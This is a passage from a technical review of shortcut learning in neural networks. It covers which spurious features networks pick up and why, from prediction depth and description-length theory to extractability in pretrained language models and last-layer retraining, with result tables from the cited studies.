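| Photographs (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.0% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Characters (5.0) | 98.3% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.8% |
| Digits (2.2) | Characters (5.0) | 50.5% |
| Characters, one class marked by a white patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 68.8% (±20.0) |

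Prediction depth ranked the halves correctly in all six cases, although the last result varied widely between runs. This is closer to a real forecast than most evidence on shortcuts, because Murali and colleagues measured each kind of image separately. But the test was easy, because photographs were the shortcut in all three harmless cases. Any measure that ranked photographs as hardest and the white patch as easiest would have done nearly as well.

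They then looked for shortcuts in chest X-rays. The network had to detect a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest drain, so many of the sick patients' X-rays showed a drain. The network's AUC (here, the chance that it scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one) was 0.94 when the sick patients had drains and 0.74 when they did not. After the first epoch, or pass through the training data, many images had a low prediction depth, and the peaks at these early layers hardly changed afterwards. Heat maps showed that the early layers were responding to drains and other irrelevant marks.

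A low prediction depth is only a warning sign, because ordinary digits have a low depth without any shortcut. Murali and colleagues were suspicious of the X-ray result because radiologists find the task hard, but needed the heat maps to see what the network was using. The AUC of 0.74 without drains shows that the network had learned something besides the drain.

### Groups that separate in the first epochs

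Yang and colleagues look at the network's outputs instead of its layers. They prove that, early in training, the network gives different outputs for examples whose shortcut matches the label than for those whose shortcut doesn't, if the matching group is large enough. In a small convolutional network trained on coloured digits, colour almost entirely determined the output up to the second epoch. Their method, Spare, groups each class's examples by their early outputs, then trains more often on the smaller groups. They report worst-group accuracy up to 21.1% higher than with earlier methods.

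Another of their theorems, about a slightly later stage of training, compares the features' noise-to-signal ratios (how much a feature varies relative to its size). If the shortcut's ratio is a tenth of the core feature's, the core feature contributes at most about 0.14 to an output that should be 1 or −1, apart from small error terms. Like LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, this one requires the share of disagreeing examples to shrink towards zero, and it describes the network at a particular time early in training, not the finished network.

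Both of Yang and colleagues' results rest on a 2020 proof by Hu and colleagues that a two-layer network initially learns almost like a linear model of its inputs. This would explain why networks start learning linear shortcuts before slabs and XOR, but it cannot explain why the networks of Shah and colleagues learned 5-slabs over 7-slabs, since neither is linearly correlated with the label.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found indirect evidence of the same early phase in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. During the first few epochs, its early and late layers had very similar activations, which suggests that the layers between them did little nonlinear processing. Many units in the early and middle layers also responded mainly to one class. Ranadive and colleagues suspect that these units were crude, nearly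 linear solutions to the task.

Most of this selectivity disappeared from those layers within a few epochs. Removing the selective units did more damage early in training than later. When Ranadive and colleagues suppressed selectivity from the beginning, the network ended up less accurate, but suppressing it from the fifth epoch made little difference. A crude early solution can therefore help a network learn even if the network later relies on it less.

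### When the early feature lasts

Whether an early shortcut lasts seems to depend on whether it misclassifies any training examples, because those examples still produce large gradients. Brightness correctly classified all the altered cat and dog photographs, so almost no gradient remained for learning anything else. The shortcut also made no errors on the separated crescents, which may be why longer training did not help.

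When the shortcut and the core feature disagree on some training examples, a network can fit those examples either by learning the core feature or by memorising them. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulated networks eventually learned XOR. They saw new examples at every step, so they could not memorise them. The networks of Shah and colleagues saw the same examples repeatedly, memorised most of those that disagreed, and kept relying on the linear feature. On Waterbirds, longer training reduced errors in the worst group, but the network probably also memorised some of the rarest images.

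Early learning therefore predicts which feature the network finally relies on well when exceptions are absent or easy to memorise, but poorly when the network has to learn the core feature to fit them. It is also an imperfect measure of availability, because a network can learn a shortcut sooner if it matches the label more often, as the factor 2*a* − 1 shows. Murali and colleagues avoided this problem by using paired images to measure each feature's difficulty separately, but this requires data in which the features do not always occur together.

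## Short descriptions, parameter space and the amount of data

Features that networks learn early also tend to take little information to describe, and some researchers think this is why networks learn them early. The standard measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. A program that tells triangles from squares at any size and angle has to be longer than one that tells red from blue, which can be a few lines long. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) proposed that complexity is one reason networks preferred a low-level feature to an equally predictive set of symbols, which took far more training to learn.

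### Images in which every feature agrees

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested up to four features at once. In their training images, every feature predicts the label perfectly. For example, the small objects might all be in class 1, the triangles all in class 2 and the blue objects all in class 3. A small blue triangle never appears in training, so the class a network assigns to one shows which feature it follows: class 1 for size, 2 for shape or 3 for colour.

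To score a network's reliance on a feature, they labelled images of every combination of features by that feature alone and measured the network's accuracy. With three classes, a network that follows only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for every other feature.

Scimeca and colleagues used two sets of images. DSprites contains simple figures that vary in shape, scale, orientation and position on a black background, and they added four colours. UTKFace contains about 33,000 photographs of faces, labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. They trained a fully connected network, a ResNet-20 (a small convolutional network) and a vision transformer, each from ten random starts.

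On DSprites, all three architectures scored close to 100% for colour. The fully connected network and the transformer used no other features, while ResNet-20 also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour no longer predicted the label, scale became the dominant feature.

On faces, all three architectures relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no feature dominated as colour had on DSprites. Scimeca and colleagues think the networks were using skin colour, which would fit the DSprites result. However, the ethnicity labels do not separate skin colour from other facial features.

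The networks classified new faces perfectly when all three features agreed, yet none of the three could account for this by itself. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled feature. The networks may instead have combined the labelled ones. With two classes, a network that took a majority vote of ethnicity, gender and age would score 100% when all three agreed and only 75% for each one separately.

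### The smallest network that can learn each feature

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Scimeca and colleagues estimated it. They trained ResNet-20s of different widths on each DSprites feature and recorded the smallest network that could memorise the labels with a training error below 1%. The last column shows their estimates of how much of the parameter space (the set of all possible parameter values) leads to each feature.

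| Feature | Parameters needed | Order of preference in ResNet-20 | Order of basin size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

Ranking the four features by number of parameters gives the same order as ResNet-20's preferences, a match that a random ranking would produce one time in 24. The measure is coarse, since each step up multiplies the number of parameters by about four. It also depends on whether training succeeds, and a small network might be able to represent a rule that gradient descent fails to find. Scimeca and colleagues did not estimate the complexity of the features in faces.

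### Basins and paths

A basin of attraction is the region of starting parameters from which training leads to a particular kind of solution. To compare basin sizes, Scimeca and colleagues first trained a ResNet-20 to follow one feature, on images where only that feature predicted the label. They then moved its parameters a random distance and trained it again for 50 epochs. The further they could move the parameters before the network stopped following the feature, the larger they took that feature's basin to be.

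Networks that followed colour returned to it even after large random moves in parameter space, whereas the others gradually shifted to colour. But a large enough random move is equivalent to a new random start, and training from a random start leads to colour anyway, so the result for colour largely repeats the original preference. The order of basin sizes among the other features is more informative. Shape had a larger basin than scale, although ResNet-20 preferred scale. On faces, the basin sizes matched the preferences, but the retrained networks did not settle clearly on any feature.

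They also joined pairs of networks that relied on different features by a curve through parameter space, along which every network still classified the training images correctly. On the curve between a colour network and an orientation network, the networks relied on colour along almost the whole length. On the curve between ethnicity and gender, they relied on ethnicity for a longer part than on gender. This fits the idea that solutions based on simple features are more abundant, though one curve samples very little of such a high-dimensional space.

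Scimeca and colleagues found that on DSprites, the loss rose more slowly around solutions based on the features the networks preferred. On faces, the loss rose faster around solutions based on gender than around those based on age, even though the networks preferred gender.

### Simple functions and their share of parameter space

To explain why simple features might have more solutions, Scimeca and colleagues cite a bound that Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, applied to neural networks. If someone picks a network's parameters at random, the probability *P*(*f*) that it computes the function *f* satisfies

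*P*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*)

where *K*(*f*) is an estimate of the function's complexity, and *a* and *b* are constants for a given kind of network. If *a* is 1, every extra bit of complexity halves the upper limit, so a function that takes 10 more bits to describe has a limit about 1,000 times lower.

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this on a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs, which can compute almost all of the 2^128 possible functions. They sampled up to ten billion random sets of parameters and found that every function that appeared often was simple, as measured by a compression algorithm.

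*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) points out that the bound limits how probable a complex function can be, but does not force simple functions to be more probable. Using the bound to explain why a trained network favours simple functions also assumes that gradient descent finds functions roughly in proportion to their share of the parameters that fit the data. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) found that how often gradient descent finds a function approximately matches this share in small networks.

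### Whether the cause lies in the features alone

Different architectures preferred the same features, but this does not establish the common cause that Scimeca and colleagues infer, one "that depends solely on the nature of the cues, rather than the architectures". When colour was present, the fully connected network and the transformer ignored every other DSprites feature, so the architectures' rankings can be compared only for first place. The measurements of complexity, basins and paths all came from ResNet-20. The three architectures could also agree because they share components that favour simple functions.

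A stronger test keeps the data fixed and changes the network's bias toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues did this by increasing the spread of a ten-layer network's random starting weights, which makes complex functions more common among random networks. They trained the network on half of the 128 possible inputs until it made no errors on them. It usually learned a function simpler than the true one when the spread was small, and a more complex one when the spread was large.

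*Neural Redshift* made a similar change and measured reliance on a shortcut. The images showed a digit beside a band of colour, and both the digit's value and the colour's intensity predicted the label. The experimenters multiplied the input to each activation function by a constant. For activations such as tanh and sine, a larger constant makes random networks compute more complex functions. Trained networks used colour when the constant was small. Their accuracy on the digit was highest at intermediate constants and fell at larger ones.

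In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the network's activation function. They used a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR, in which each image pairs a digit with a photograph. With ReLU units, the network again ignored the photograph. They then searched for activation functions that made newly trained networks rely on one half or the other, and found one for each. The search used validation images in which only the desired half predicted the label, information that is unavailable in ordinary training. Even with the function found for photographs, the network relied mainly on the digit if training continued long enough.

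These experiments contradict the claim that the choice depends on the features alone. They are compatible with the weaker claim that ordinary architectures are all biased toward simple functions and so tend to use the same features.

### The cost of a rule in bits

Scimeca and colleagues made all features equally predictive, so complexity alone could decide between them. When a complex feature predicts the label better, its accuracy has to be weighed against its complexity. The minimum description length principle puts both in the same units. As Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains, its simplest version chooses the rule *H* that minimises

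*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D*|*H*)

where *L*(*H*) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and *L*(*D*|*H*) is the number needed to describe the data *D* with the rule's help. A label to which the rule gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits. A guess at 50% costs one bit, and a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing.

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) use this principle to predict which feature a network will rely on. The description of the rule has a fixed length, but the description of its errors grows with the number of training examples, *N*. A complex feature is therefore worth using only when there are enough examples for its greater accuracy to shorten the description of the errors by more than the feature lengthens the description of the rule.

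Suppose that a rule based on the background takes 100 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, while a rule based on the bird takes 1,000 bits and is right 99% of the time. If each rule states its confidence accurately, the labels cost an average of 0.469 bits each with the background rule and 0.081 bits with the bird rule. The totals are equal when

100 + 0.469*N* = 1,000 + 0.081*N*

which gives *N* ≈ 2,300.

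| Training examples | Total with the background rule | Total with the bird rule |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 334 bits | 1,040 bits |
| 2,318 | 1,187 bits | 1,187 bits |
| 10,000 | 4,790 bits | 1,808 bits |

Below about 190 examples, listing the labels at one bit each takes fewer bits than using either rule. If both rules were equally accurate, their totals in bits would rise at the same rate with more examples, and the simpler rule would always be preferred, as in the experiments of Scimeca and colleagues.

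The switching point therefore depends on the amount of data as well as on the two features. With 1,500 examples, the background rule gives the shorter description if it is right more than about 82% of the time. With 10,000 examples, it has to be right about 97.5% of the time.

### Whose description length

The length of a rule depends on the language used to describe it. Grünwald notes that the lengths given by any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a constant. With small amounts of data, however, that constant can decide the result.

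Hermann and Lampinen's networks preferred an easy feature that was right 80% of the time to an XOR feature that was right 90% of the time. Over 256 examples, encoding the labels would take about 65 fewer bits with the XOR feature than with the easy one. In a language that already includes XOR, specifying which of the 120 pairs of digits to use takes only about 7 bits. The shortest program in that language would therefore use XOR, unlike the networks. A theory of networks needs a measure of how hard a rule is for a network to learn.

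Marty and colleagues measure this with prequential coding, in which a sender transmits labels to a receiver who already has the inputs:

1. Both begin with the same untrained network and the same training method.
2. The sender encodes a block of labels using the network's predictions, so poor predictions cost more bits.
3. Both train a new network on all the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block.
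4. They repeat this until the receiver has every label.

The early networks predict badly, so encoding the labels takes more bits than it would with the final network. Marty and colleagues take the total number of extra bits as the length of the rule. For instance, if a network guesses for the first 500 examples and is always right afterwards, its rule is about 500 bits long. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

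Strictly, this code describes only the labels, not the rule. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the interpretation a firmer basis by proving that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the expected excess is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters. The bound could still be far from the true length, and the condition probably excludes some of Marty and colleagues' networks, which they trained on noisy labels and stopped early.

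### Colours, digits and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested their theory on handwritten digits. They trained small fully connected networks to tell 0–4 from 5–9, using different numbers of images, then shuffled one feature at a time in the test images to see how much accuracy fell.

In one setting, the digit always predicted the label correctly and its colour did 75% of the time. Each label takes 0.81 bits to encode given the colour and none given the digit, so every 1,000 examples offset about 810 bits of extra complexity in the digit rule. As predicted, the networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on the digit when trained on many.

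Marty and colleagues made the prediction without looking at which feature these networks chose. They estimated the description length of each feature by training separate networks on data in which only that feature predicted the label. They also included half-learned versions of each rule, such as one that recognises only the rough outline of a digit, which have shorter descriptions but make more errors. They predicted that the networks would switch features at the dataset size where the rule with the shortest total description changed from one feature to the other.

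Across settings that varied in noise and complexity, the predicted and observed dataset sizes had a correlation of 0.976. When the colour was less predictive, the networks stopped using it sooner. The switch was more gradual than predicted because the theory included only rules that use one feature or the other, while real networks used both for a while.

This method requires training many networks to predict the behaviour of one. The result does not establish that networks minimise description length. A network that cannot yet recognise digits has to rely on colour, whatever principle governs its learning, and the learning curves that show when it can recognise digits also determine the predicted description length. It would be useful to compare the method with a simpler forecast, that the network switches from colour to digits once a network trained only on digits is right more than 75%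 of the time.

Other researchers have found similar switches in tasks without a shortcut feature. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes a critical dataset size below which memorising the examples is more efficient for a network than learning the general rule, because memorising becomes less efficient with every new example.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on sequences of balls drawn from a fixed set of urns, each with its own mix of ball types. A network could estimate the mix from the balls seen so far or memorise the urns, which is more complex but fits the training data better. With a moderate number of urns, networks tended to estimate first and memorise later. A formula that weighed accuracy against complexity, with three fitted constants, tracked which strategy a network was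 closer to, with a correlation of about 0.99. The fitted penalty on complexity was smaller for wider networks, so how much complexity counted against a rule again depended on the network as well as the data.

### When more data makes reliance worse

More data weakens reliance on a shortcut when the shortcut is simpler and less predictive than the core feature. The theory predicts that more data strengthens this reliance when the shortcut is more complex and more predictive. Marty and colleagues tested this prediction by flipping 15% of the labels, so that a network using only the digit could be right at most 85% of the time. They also made colour and a watermark, a pattern in the last column of pixels, perfectly predictive of the label when combined, though neither was predictive alone. The watermark showed which of two sources an image came from, and the relationship between colour and label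 was reversed between the sources. To use this shortcut, a network had to learn 100 arbitrary watermark patterns, 50 for each source.

Reliance on the digit rose as the training set grew, then fell as the networks learned the watermarks. Networks trained on an intermediate amount of data would therefore perform best on images from a new source. Adding more watermark patterns delayed the shift to the watermarks, as the theory predicts. Greater reliance on the watermarks in these experiments does not mean a greater shortcut bias, because an optimal classifier would also use them.

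Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, found a practical case where more data did harm. They trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays from one hospital dataset, and adding a second dataset lowered worst-group accuracy across the two in 43% of the 108 comparisons. A disease can be several times more common in one dataset than in another (pneumonia appeared in 6.8% of one dataset's images and 1.3% of another's), so signs of where an X-ray came from became a shortcut. In 37 of the 47 comparisons where accuracy fell, the network improved on patients for whom this shortcut gave the right answer and got worse on the others.

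When Compton and colleagues mixed the sources but kept the total number of images the same, accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons. The extra images had helped, and the harm came from a shortcut that did not exist in the data from a single hospital.

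## How pretraining changes which features are easy to use

Marty and colleagues measured how many bits a network that starts from random parameters needs to learn a feature. Most networks used in practice start from pretrained parameters instead, and pretraining can make a complicated feature easy to learn. For instance, a network trained from scratch needs many examples to learn a rule of grammar, but a language model, which has already learned to predict words in large amounts of text, needs far fewer. How available a feature is therefore depends on the starting model as well as on the feature.

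### Grammar that a model encodes but does not use

Developers usually adapt a pretrained model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on examples of that task. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues tested a version of the language model BERT that had been fine-tuned to classify whether one sentence follows from another. It classified "the judge followed the lawyer" as following from "the lawyer followed the judge", apparently because the two sentences contain the same words. In the training data, 90% of the examples with word overlap had the label "entailment", and the other 10% did not. Probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with more than 90% accuracy. The model therefore seemed to have the information for a better rule, and the 10% of counterexamples in the training data favored that rule over word overlap.

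*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposed that two quantities together predict which feature a fine-tuned model will use. One is how extractable the core feature is from the pretrained model, compared with the shortcut. The other is the share of training examples that are counterexamples to the shortcut, meaning they contain the shortcut without the core feature. In the paper's experiments, the core feature alone determines the label, and the examples fall into four groups.

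| Core feature | Shortcut | Label | Share of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 1 | Large |
| Absent | Absent | 0 | Large |
| Absent | Present | 0 | Varied from 0% to 50% |
| Present | Absent | 1 | None |

### Extractability as the area under a learning curve

Lovering and colleagues measured extractability with prequential description length, the coding scheme that Marty and colleagues later applied to digits and colours. The code length of each label is the model's loss on it, in bits, just before training on it, so the total is the area under the curve of loss against the number of examples seen.

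Suppose a model's loss on one feature falls linearly from 1 bit to 0 over the first 40 examples, and its loss on another feature does so over the first 800. The areas under the two loss curves are 20 bits and 400 bits. A probe trained on 1,000 examples could score 100% on both features, because final accuracy depends only on where the curve ends.

Lovering and colleagues trained all of the model's parameters, not just a linear probe. A feature can therefore get a low bit count even if the model does not yet represent it in a simple form, as long as the model could quickly learn to do so.

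In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) define a version of this measure for fine-tuning that subtracts the bits the fine-tuned model would still need for the same number of new examples. Without the subtraction, random labels would look like a feature that is very hard to extract, although they contain nothing to extract. The correction matters little for Lovering and colleagues, whose labels have no noise. Donoway and colleagues also point out that the bit count can depend on the training algorithm, even when the data and starting parameters are the same.

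### Four rules for sequences of numbers

Lovering and colleagues first tested an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, without pretraining. Its inputs were sequences of ten numbers from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the shortcut was always the presence of the number 2. They paired this shortcut with four core features and measured the bits for each on 200,000 examples.

| Core feature | Thousands of bits for the shortcut | Thousands of bits for the core feature | Shortcut bits ÷ core bits |
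|---|---|---|---|
| The number 1 appears | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.26 |
| The first two numbers are equal | 0.42 | 175.74 | 0.0024 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 0.37 | 242.20 | 0.0015 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 0.37 | 397.64 | 0.0009 |

A ratio above 1 means the core feature is easier to extract than the shortcut. For the first core feature, Lovering and colleagues give the ratio as 1.259 in a table and 1.295 in a graph, a difference that doesn't affect the argument. The rounded bit counts are consistent with any ratio from about 1.20 to 1.28, so 1.259 is probably right and the graph has two digits swapped.

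When the core feature was the number 1, the network made no errors once 200 of the training examples (0.1%) contradicted the shortcut. When the core feature involved the first and last numbers, the network kept following the shortcut even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

The comparison covers only two extremes, since no core feature had a ratio between 0.0024 and 1.26. The largest bit counts are also inflated, because the classifiers overfitted the small early blocks and then assigned high probability to wrong labels in the next ones. Sending 200,000 labels at one bit each would take 200,000 bits, less than the count for either of the last two features.

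### Twenty grammar datasets

The main test used four pretrained language models, BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2, and an LSTM that started only from GloVe word vectors, which represent a word by the same numbers in every sentence. The task was to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and the core feature was whether a sentence obeyed one of three rules:

- A verb must agree with its subject.
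- Words such as "ever" need a suitable context, usually a negation ("no girl ever played").
- A verb may lack its object only in certain constructions ("I know what you recognized").

Lovering and colleagues made 20 datasets by combining these rules with shortcuts such as sentence length, tense or the presence of particular words. In one dataset, the noun just before the verb was singular in every grammatical sentence, as in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman". A counterexample kept the singular noun but broke the rule by changing "wound" to "wounds". Each training set began with 2,000 sentences, so a counterexample rate of 0.1% meant two sentences and 50% meant 1,000.

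For each dataset, they averaged a model's F-score (a combination of precision and recall) over the counterexample rates and test groups. A model that adopts the core feature after few counterexamples has a high average. They calculated the rank correlation between this average and each of four measures of extractability. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are opposite.

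| Starting model | Bits for the core feature | Bits for the shortcut | Shortcut bits ÷ core bits | Shortcut bits − core bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.72 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| RoBERTa | −0.26 (not significant) | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| T5 | −0.91 | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | −0.56 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| LSTM with GloVe | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.44 (not significant) | 0.14 (not significant) | 0.10 (not significant) |

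For all four language models, the easier the core feature was relative to the shortcut, the sooner the model used it. If the core feature was the easier of the two, models used it even without counterexamples, when both features predicted the label perfectly. The LSTM learned only 11 of the 20 tasks and needed 50% counterexamples for most of those, which left little variation to predict.

Lovering and colleagues found that probing accuracy had no predictive power. In 18 of the 20 datasets, the four language models could learn each feature well when it appeared without the other. These results support the suspicion that Lampinen and colleagues' experiments raised, that two features can differ in availability even when a probe decodes both perfectly.

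For T5, however, the core feature's bits alone predicted the outcome better than either measure that compared the core feature with the shortcut. GPT-2's result depends on how one scores the outcome. When Lovering and colleagues scored it as the lowest counterexample rate at which a model became almost perfect, the correlation with the ratio was −0.79 for BERT and −0.71 for RoBERTa, but only −0.29 for GPT-2, which was not significant. The correlations are negative because an easier core feature needs fewer counterexamples.

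### What the correlations leave open

The predictor and the outcome in the grammar experiments overlap. It is hard to write a grammatical sentence that contains the core feature but not the shortcut, because a word like "ever" needs something like a negation to be grammatical. Lovering and colleagues therefore measured the bits for the core feature by training a model to separate sentences with both features from sentences with only the shortcut. A fine-tuned model has to make the same distinction to stop following the shortcut, so how quickly it learns to do this in one experiment should predict how quickly it does in the other, whether or not the theory is correct. The bits for the shortcut come from a different comparison, so their correlations of 0.55 to 0.80 for three of the models are less circular.

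The training data also fit a third rule, "both features are present", because the core feature never appears without the shortcut. In the number sequences, networks could be tested on examples with the core feature alone. They failed when the core feature was one of the harder ones, because they had learned it only in combination with the shortcut. The grammar tests had no such examples, so a network could score high on them and still have the same problem.

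Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that extractability is the cause. They did not change a feature's extractability and observe the effect. They also did not measure the extractability of word overlap in BERT, so their explanation of the original puzzle is an extrapolation.

Their published bit counts do show how much the order of features depends on the starting model. The table gives the ratio of the shortcut's bits to the core feature's bits for three of the subject–verb datasets.

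| Shortcut | BERT | RoBERTa | T5 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agrees with the nearest noun (one noun after the subject) | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.75 |
| Verb agrees with the nearest noun (one or more nouns after the subject) | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Noun before the verb is singular (one or more nouns after the subject) | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.3 | 0.39 |

In the first row, agreement with the subject is easier than the shortcut for three models and harder for GPT-2. In the last row, agreement is easier only for T5. The ranking of these features by availability therefore depends on the model. The LSTM needed between 946 and 5,872 bits to detect core features that BERT detected with 93 to 443, but the two models differ in architecture as well as in pretraining.

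### From one million words to thirty billion

Varying the amount of pretraining isolates its effect more cleanly. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did this with RoBERTa in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They pretrained three models at each of four data sizes (1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words) and included the public RoBERTa-base model, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

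Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned these 13 models on 20 tasks that paired a linguistic feature with a surface feature. For example, the main verb might end in "-ing" in exactly the sentences where "the" came before "a". Both features predicted every training label, but they predicted conflicting labels for the test sentences. A model scored 1 if it always followed the linguistic feature and −1 if it always followed the surface feature. In further runs, they replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones in which only the linguistic feature predicted the right label.

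In control tasks, most of the models could learn each feature when it was the only one available, but models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on two of the four linguistic features. Models came to prefer linguistic features only after much more pretraining.

| Words of pretraining | Share of counterexamples at which linguistic features began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1% (the change was never complete) |
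| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Close to 0%, though surface features still often won |

The models relied on some surface features more than others. RoBERTa-base usually ignored the presence of "the", even when that word's presence predicted every label, and most models made little use of sentence length. Reliance on capital letters at the start of each word was much more persistent. When these competed with irregular past-tense verbs, RoBERTa-base needed 10 counterexamples among 10,000 sentences to switch to the verbs, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100.

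Warstadt and colleagues conclude that a model first learns to represent linguistic features and only later learns which features matter. But their controls measured accuracy after fine-tuning on a full training set, and accuracy can reach its ceiling while the number of bits is still falling. The later "preference" may therefore be a further rise in extractability. Measuring the number of bits at each stage of pretraining could distinguish the two explanations, but they did not do this.

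The last step of the comparison is also less controlled than the others. RoBERTa-base was pretrained on news and web pages as well as the encyclopedia articles and books that Warstadt and colleagues used, and it was a single model. They also used smaller networks for some of the smaller training sets. The results from 10 million to 1 billion words, which don't include RoBERTa-base, show the same trend.

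### Retraining the last layer

These experiments measure extractability before fine-tuning. Decodability after training is a poor guide to reliance, as the Waterbirds networks with refitted last layers showed. The method behind that refitting is deep feature reweighting, which Kirichenko and colleagues developed:

1. Train the whole network on the ordinary data, shortcut included.
2. Throw away its last layer and freeze the rest.
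3. Take a small held-out set and sample the same number of examples from every group, so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label.
4. Train a new linear layer on these examples, with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero. Repeat this with ten random samples and average the weights.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Worst-group accuracy before | Worst-group accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
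| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% |

Average accuracy fell on all four datasets, including from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds, because the new layer stopped using a feature that usually helps. Part of the gain in the worst groups may come from making the groups equal in size, which also removes the network's bias toward the more common label.

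A small example shows why a probe cannot detect the problem. Suppose that the last layer receives one number for the bird and one for the background, each 1 for "water" and −1 for "land", and computes

score = bird + 3 × background

When the bird and the background point to different classes, the network's prediction always follows the background. A probe for the bird gives the background a weight of 0 and is always right. The probe and the last layer read the same activations, so the reliance on the background comes entirely from the last layer's weight of 3, which the probe replaces with its own. Real networks can behave much like this. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's score for an image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

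A probe on these networks may also mainly detect features they learned from ImageNet that fine-tuning didn't erase. This can't be the whole explanation, because the networks Kirichenko and colleagues trained on paired images started from random parameters.

Sometimes the core feature could not be decoded with high accuracy. This happened when a digit matched the label in every training image and the other half of the image was a photograph of a car or truck, which was the core feature. The core feature could still be recovered when clothing or other digits replaced the photographs. Retraining also only partly corrected a ResNet-50 that favoured texture over shape, raising the share of its decisions that followed shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. A network trained throughout on images with scrambled textures reached 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient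 for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that a retrained network could still be susceptible to shortcuts.

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports that a linear classifier on a network's activations, such as its last layer, tends to rely on simple features. Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction varies equally and none are correlated. It can remove this tendency without any knowledge of the shortcut, and it also improved deep feature reweighting. So large features have an advantage inside a network, as the features that Hermann and colleagues amplified did at its input.

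### Tests on current models

The same gap between decoding and use appears in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tracked the evidence for the right answer through three such models on twelve benchmarks. Probes could decode this evidence from intermediate layers, but it had little effect on the output until the final layers. Swapping activations between inputs changed the answer only when the swap was made in the late layers.

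*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) trained probes on the image encoders of six models to tell altered images from unaltered ones. On examples where the models were insensitive to visual changes, the encoders carried information about the alteration, but the models changed their answers in only 2% to 11% of cases. Selecting examples where the models were insensitive makes low percentages likely, and a model may be right to keep its answer if the alteration isn't relevant to the question.

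Neither study measures extractability before fine-tuning and reliance after it. Few studies have directly repeated Lovering and colleagues' test on current models, and most recent work covers only part of the relation. For example, in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) raised the strength of a spurious correlation from 10% to 90% under three fine-tuning methods, and found that models often but not always got worse. This tests the effect of evidence in the data, which is one half of Lovering and colleagues' hypothesis. In *Belief-Sim* (2026), removing a shortcut changed 11% of a Qwen model's answers on one test when the whole model had been fine-tuned, and none when only its final classifier had been. In most of the paper's other comparisons, reliance on the shortcut was low under both methods.

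The closest recent result comes from *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026), which taught language models new factual relations derived from ones they already knew. The models generalised a new relation better when a linear probe could read the original relation's answers from the pretrained model. The correlation stayed between 0.77 and 0.91 in every model after controlling for any one of four other factors.

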